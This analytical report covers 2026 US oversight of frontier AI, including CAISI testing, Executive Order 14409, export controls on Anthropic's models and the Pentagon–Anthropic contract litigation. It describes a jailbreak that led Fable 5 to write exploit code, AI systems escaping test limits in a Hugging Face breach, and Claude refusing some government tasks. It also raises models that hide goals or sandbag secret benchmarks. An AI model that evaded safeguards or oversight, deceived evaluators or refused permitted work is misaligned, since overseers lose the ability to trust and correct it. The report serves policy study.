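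Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the project's cost at more than $100 million. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real, and about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

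On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions, according to NIST.

CAISI's tests focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its evaluators often need a version of the model without the usual safeguards, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past it. Specialists from other agencies can take part and comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place on classified systems. Evaluators can't tell whether a model's advice about a weapon is correct without knowing the right answer, which may be secret.

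CAISI can't force a company to take part, and it has far less money than the companies it tests. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said CAISI lacks the staff and computing power for rigorous testing. She thought the new partnerships could help by providing more resources. If those resources come from the companies, though, CAISI will depend more on the firms whose models it judges.

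### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump planned to sign an order on testing frontier models on May 21. Company executives were already travelling to the ceremony when he postponed it, according to Fortune (2026). He said the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. CyberScoop described a draft that would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

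He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, without a ceremony. The text was nearly identical to a leaked version of the May draft, as Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted, but the period of government access had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Trump gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also work out the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
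2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development crosses that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting others such as the national cyber director and the head of CISA.
3. If the model crosses it, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
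5. Nothing in this part of the order authorises officials to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait much longer. In the same order, the White House told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defences, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations are the least able to find flaws in their own systems, so early visibility is worth much more to the country if it reaches them.

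The shorter period makes the process easier to run, which matters a lot for a government with few qualified testers. Lawfare cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that six models recently came out within three months. If each had gone through a full review, officials would have been reviewing two models at any time under a 30-day limit, and six under a 90-day limit.

But the government's 30 days of access doesn't give defenders long. Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Thirty days is about a sixth of the shorter estimate and 4 per cent of the longer one.

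The order also covers only cyber capability, so a model could be very good at helping to design a pathogen, or at deceiving its overseers, without counting as a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements partly make up for this by including tests for biological and chemical dangers, but loss of control gets much less attention than safety researchers would give it.

Trump ruled out using this section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, but he didn't limit the powers officials already have under other laws. The White House nevertheless presented the order as a promise of restraint. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it posted on social media, as Fortune (2026) reported. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two new models.

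### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

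Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that the effects went beyond people who log in to a chatbot. Many businesses have software that automatically sends code or customer data to a model, so a foreign employee using it may be using a controlled model without knowing it. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 that month. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, linked that loss to the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

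The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected to the decision and to how officials had made it. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company says it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet stop every jailbreak, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

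The public has mostly heard Anthropic's side, and the company had a lot of money at stake. Its technical claim is still fairly strong, because Amazon and the government took part in the review and could have contradicted it. Officials may have had other, secret reasons. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, which suggests that the Amazon finding was not officials' only concern.

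The controls ended in two stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 it lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

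Lutnick attached conditions that Anthropic had agreed to, which were to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. He added that his department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He also wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the government had just ruled out an approval requirement.

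In a similar case at the time, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners because the White House asked it to. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Controls that protect America's lead in AI can therefore give allies a reason to depend less on American models.

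Early access to the model did little to prevent the dispute. In the weeks before the launch, the American government, the UK AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Officials knew a lot about the model but still restricted it three days after its release. They had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts.

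Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability and breadth. It might score higher on ease of use, since it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The scale would help engineers decide what to fix first, but it doesn't settle what score should allow a government to withdraw a product.

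### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by the start of August, roughly on schedule, and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or disclose that a company took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered in September that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

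In August the White House told developers that the programme would not cover models with openly available weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. Testing before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The exclusion may do little harm for now. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out, but found it only about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. A voluntary American programme would also have little influence over a Chinese developer. The exclusion will become harder to defend if open models catch up with closed ones.

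The NSA wanted broader access, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it was talking to developers about "access to all the models". He wouldn't say whether any company had yet shown the agency an unreleased model. Access could mean using a model on the developer's computers, running it inside a government system, or using it to test the security of classified networks. The NSA is a customer as well as a tester, and Kosiba's strategy is partly meant to get the best models to the agency's own staff sooner.

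During the summer, several AI systems acted outside the limits their developers had set for tests, most seriously in the Hugging Face breach. In early August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were preparing secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

These incidents exposed a weakness in timing checks to a model's release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI, so a check in the month before release could have come too late. The order lets developers consult the government earlier, while a model is still under development, but they decide when. Release is a natural time for an agency worried about criminals and foreign spies to check a model, because outsiders can then start using it. A safety researcher who fears loss of control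 would want checks to begin during training and continue while the company uses the model internally.

### A pause that officials requested in private

One use of early access concerned encryption. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could, given enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It's unclear whether all of them paused.

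The public learned of this through separate announcements. On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers saw little practical danger in it. On December 2, the NSA warned that discoveries by AI companies, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a second statement, the NSA and two other offices said that recent advances presented no "immediate and widespread threat". In *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'*, Reuters could not reconcile the two statements.

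On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the post-quantum standards.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" under something like a secret regulatory regime. His account is a single report based on unnamed sources, and he doesn't name the models or say what authority officials relied on. But it is consistent with other events that summer. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and Lutnick had reserved the right to restore controls on Anthropic's models. Companies also have good reason to agree to such requests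 after seeing a rival lose its main product for 18 days.

If VandeHei is right, agencies that usually favour speed have been slowing frontier AI, which is what many safety researchers want. But the researchers can't tell which dangers prompted the delays, whether the companies fixed the problems, or whether officials treated all the companies alike.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The encryption warning shows classified testing at its best. Anyone who reads the full method may be able to use it, and Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Defenders don't need the method, since a bank can switch to the newer standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones.

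Even here, secrecy provides only limited time. American and British officials had been aiming to complete the change by the start of 2031, and a secret that several laboratories have found independently is unlikely to last that long. The vague warnings also made it harder for people to decide how urgently to spend money on new systems, because official statements appeared to conflict.

Software flaws are different, because the people who maintain a program have to know about a flaw before they can repair it. Secrecy helps while they write and distribute the repair, but afterwards it mostly helps attackers who find the same flaw themselves. The clearinghouse in Trump's order is a reasonable answer, provided that it actually reports flaws to the maintainers.

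There is also a case for keeping the benchmark secret. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, and a rival who knew the threshold would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. This justifies hiding the questions, but the administration has hidden much more. It doesn't explain why the public can't know what kinds of ability the government measures, how many models it has reviewed, or how many it has held back.

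American and British testers have both published useful results without giving attackers instructions. The UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still restricting the model. CAISI publishes assessments of Chinese models, and its evaluation of Kimi K3 compares that model with American ones running without their safeguards. The evaluation includes success rates on a test of building complete exploits but omits the exploits. It would be hard to argue that similar figures become dangerous when an American model is being evaluated, not just used for comparison.

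The stronger objection to publication is that if the government announced it had delayed a particular company's model, foreign spies would know where to look. Officials could reduce this risk by reporting totals every few months instead of individual decisions, or by naming a model only after its release.

Some people who accept the need for testing worry that it could concentrate power. Lawfare argues that a secret NSA benchmark lets officials favour some firms over others, since firms that are not trusted partners may be less prepared for new attacks. It also argues that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one. Its contributors thought the order was justified despite these risks, given the seriousness of the cyber threat.

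The NSA's position makes the problem worse because General Joshua Rudd has led both the NSA and US Cyber Command. In the spring he set up a task force to bring companies' AI models onto the two organisations' most secret networks. So the official who judges whether a model is dangerous has also been responsible for using such models in attack and defence. During the 30 days of access, his staff could find software flaws that they would rather keep than report. Trump called for "appropriate" limits on how the government may use the models, but left the details to the confidential framework.

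There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused its access. But the agency has for decades asked outsiders to trust judgements they can't check. That trust proved partly deserved in the case of the 1970s cipher standard, though outsiders learned this only more than ten years later.

### Who should test, and who should decide

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is placed to catch mistakes. To add a second opinion within the secret system, it recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and qualified staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from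 depending on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

A second assessment is valuable only if it is independent of the first. Suppose the NSA's benchmark misses 10 per cent of dangerous models. An assessor using different tests might catch seven in ten of those, leaving 3 per cent undetected. An assessor reusing the NSA's tests might catch only one in ten, leaving 9 per cent. The research centres are independent of the companies, but they work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they may be better at catching technical errors than at challenging what the agency wants.

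Another option is to put CAISI, a civilian agency, in charge. It already has agreements with the main developers, covers more than cyber risks, and has no operations of its own that would benefit from an unreported flaw. Its weakness is capacity. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption emergency. That may well be true today, but it partly reflects how governments have chosen to spend money. Congress could pay for a stronger CAISI, or CAISI could lead and borrow NSA specialists, much as it does now through the TRAINS Taskforce. However, civilian control wouldn't guarantee independence from the president, especially with White House officials reportedly helping to run CAISI.

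Anthropic's answer is a law. In its June statement it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On November 30 Dario Amodei proposed five rules for the most advanced models, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out:

- Developers would assess risks from training and using models internally, as well as from releasing them.
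- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones.
- The government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

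These rules come closer to safety researchers' concerns than anything in Trump's order, because four of them apply to what happens inside a company before release. The waiting period targets AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary waiting period of only 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests that a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals must wait too.

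Amodei's position appears to have changed. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply.

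Requiring the government to persuade a judge, rather than letting an agency decide, would have protected Anthropic in June, because the government could hardly have shown that the Amazon technique threatened an imminent catastrophe. But the same standard would make it hard to stop a model whose dangers are serious but uncertain, as those of new frontier models usually are. A workable compromise might let an agency halt a release for a few weeks on its own authority, then require it to give a court its reasons, in a closed hearing if necessary.

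David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models can't (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The strength of this objection depends on which models the law covers. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would exempt most small firms, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face costs that its established rivals could more easily afford. Safety advocates add that some smaller models are dangerous too, especially those that users can download and alter, and a high threshold would exempt them.

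For now, the administration prefers self-regulation. Under the September 2026 accord, companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor their models, work with independent auditors, and create an independent board to oversee the teams. They have since committed to having the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and want the board to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Trump called the accord morally binding. Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

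| Arrangement | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Officially nobody; in practice, officials through requests or export controls | Outsiders can't check the standard or the decisions |
| Federation of American Scientists | Agencies, with federally funded research centres as assessors | No new power | The centres depend on Pentagon contracts |
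| Stronger CAISI | A civilian agency with borrowed specialists | Depends on the law | Too little staff and computing power at present |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, if the government shows imminent catastrophe | Hard to act on serious but uncertain risks |
| Amodei's November proposals | Agencies or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies | The government | Costs fall hardest on new competitors |
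| September accord | Company teams and outside auditors | The company | No legal force |

By early December Congress had passed none of these safeguards into law. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* judged that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public worry about AI had made safety legislation more likely. But the measures closest to passing were three bills to tighten export restrictions on advanced chips and other technology, which lawmakers were negotiating to include in the annual defence bill. Amodei, who also supports these bills, argues that such controls would preserve the American lead and so let companies develop their models more carefully, but Congress may pass them before it requires companies to take that care.

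## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

While officials were deciding which models Anthropic could release, the company was also fighting them over whether a supplier may limit what the armed forces do with its model. They disagreed about two uses, fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. By autumn 2026, courts had ruled once for each side.

### A contract with two exceptions

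The fullest public account of the talks is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out many undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

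In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, as part of the strategy in which he ranked speed above alignment. A concession to Anthropic would therefore have been an exception to an industry-wide rule.

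Anthropic's Dario Amodei traded drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for three months. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude as either dangerous or indispensable.

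Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

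### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no such control over a company's executives. This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's two limits are wise, because if one supplier may refuse a lawful use on principle, another may refuse to support an ally or a war that its owners dislike.

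Michael testified that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in combat can't wait for a supplier to respond. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

In a television interview on November 20, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much of what military contractors do. The restrictions he described cover far more than the two uses in the court record. He may have been referring to restrictions that Anthropic had already offered to drop, or interpreting the ban on autonomous weapons very broadly.

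The Pentagon's technical argument is that a company can build its views into a model through training. In his March memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later abandoned that claim. Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it, or see what users ask it. But Anthropic trains the next version, and could in theory make it refuse certain tasks. The military tests each new model before approving it, though tests can miss concealed behaviour, as Seth and Sankarapu argued about hidden goals.

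The fear has some basis, but it applies to every developer. Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining difference was trust, and officials said they had lost trust in Anthropic partly because of its statements to the press.

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the proposed limits were based on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he wasn't second-guessing how the military operates. The research CNAS reviewed on misaligned military systems supports his caution.

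The judges who later ruled against him did too, in a way. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of the model, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that this unpredictability could justify treating Claude as a risk. The Pentagon worried that Claude would fail to act when it should. The same unpredictability is also a good reason not to let any such model choose targets by itself, because it might act when it shouldn't, which was Anthropic's worry.

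On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully holds location records, purchase histories and public posts for millions of people. When analysts had to read them one by one, the work involved protected most people's privacy. A model that can combine them all removes that protection without anyone breaking the law. A promise to obey the law wouldn't resolve Anthropic's concern, because Anthropic thinks the law is out of date.

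The Pentagon has its own testers and can check reliability for itself, which weakens the reliability argument. A limit based on reliability should also lapse as models improve. The surveillance limit depends less on reliability, because a perfectly accurate Claude would make mass surveillance more effective. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but its main objection would remain even if that problem were fixed. That objection is a judgement about policy, and the Pentagon says suppliers should not make such judgements.

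Anthropic's best reply is that it never tried to make the Pentagon stay. Amodei accepted that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help the military switch suppliers. A company that offers to leave has much less power than a veto would give it, at least while the buyer can find an adequate replacement. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from.

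### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
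| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech | The government acted over a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to object afterwards was enough |

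Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. In August she ruled that Anthropic was not an adversary likely to sabotage anything, and that officials had punished it for criticising them. She pointed out that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which made little sense if they thought the company was a saboteur. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

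In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. They held that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude, in the legal sense, by training it to refuse tasks. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

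MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority's opinion cited Claude's refusal of some tasks for government users and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Judge Lin's account. In the refusals she describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The operational dispute began with an executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The incidents show that a model's training can interfere with a user's work, but they do not show that Anthropic had tried to obstruct the military.

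The two rulings are compatible on the statutes because the laws use different words, but they conflict over why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas as noting that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. Judge Lin had already answered much the same point. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

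Each judge seems to have explained part of what happened. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the president banned Claude from agencies with no military role or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers later retreated from Hegseth's announcement, saying the designation under Section 3252 would not stop contractors from using Claude for non-Pentagon work.

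### How far the appeals ruling reaches

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, like the words around it in the statute. Otherwise, she warned, a contractor that keeps a lawful restriction in good faith must give in to the secretary or risk being officially labeled a security threat. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says that under the majority's reading, a software company could qualify as a threat because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or because it sends out updates.

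The majority thought the practical harm was modest. Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion, and the judges reasoned that cancelling its contracts on the same security grounds would have hurt its reputation just as much. They also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. But Anthropic had told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. A smaller company might not survive the same treatment, so the threat alone could make it drop a safeguard.

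Seventeen former senior security officials made a similar point in October, when they asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext". Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he signed it. The best-known signatories served Democratic presidents, which may make the administration less likely to listen. But in March, retired senior officers, former heads of the armed services, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Dean Ball, who had helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, had also backed Anthropic. Many people with security backgrounds evidently don't regard a supplier's safeguards as a threat.

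On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are little evidence for a forecast.

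For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The appeals ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement in February, he and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they had agreed in principle to replace Claude with OpenAI's models. Altman said he had guarantees against the same two uses. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes speculation that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker or even ineffective, since Hegseth had just refused Anthropic the same guarantees.

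OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. For autonomous weapons, the contract bars the system from acting by itself only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, calls this "not-quite prohibiting" the use. That is a fair reading of the clause by itself, because the clause doesn't forbid a weapon from operating without human control if the government's rules allow it.

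But OpenAI also described technical limits, and here its position is stronger than Anthropic's was:

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited where government rules require human control |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Ruled out, according to Altman |
| Where the model runs | On military systems, through partners | In the cloud only, not on devices such as drones |
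| What the supplier can see or stop | Anthropic can't see prompts or intervene | OpenAI runs the safety systems and can update its classifiers |

The two companies' limits therefore differ in what they prohibit and in who enforces them. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons covered even lawful uses, but once the model was installed the company had to trust the Pentagon to comply. OpenAI left more to the government's own rules but kept a means of checking, which it says lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A supplier that runs the safety systems seems better able to interrupt an operation than one that hands over a finished model. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement from OpenAI, although it called Anthropic's lesser control a security threat.

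OpenAI may have lost some of its freedom to update its systems since then, because Trump's June memorandum forbids companies from disabling or materially modifying national security systems without government approval.

A supplier's limits also bind only its own model. The Pentagon found a replacement for Claude within hours, so Anthropic's refusal could keep only Claude out of the two uses. Keeping all AI out of them would take a rule covering every supplier, which Congress could write. The "all lawful uses" term would then support restraint, because a ban passed by Congress would apply at once under every contract with that term, and no company would have to risk its business to defend it. Nuclear weapons look like the easiest place to start, because 96 per cent of the practitioners in IST's survey wanted a human to make any decision to use them. Surveillance would be harder, because lawmakers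 would have to define when combining lawful data becomes unlawful.

### The limits or the authority to set them

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a February statement by the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell. He said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If the statement was accurate, Anthropic was refusing to permit things that the Pentagon didn't plan to do. Hegseth's remark that the concerns were understandable is consistent with this, as is the deal with OpenAI. On this evidence, the dispute was mostly about who has the authority to set limits.

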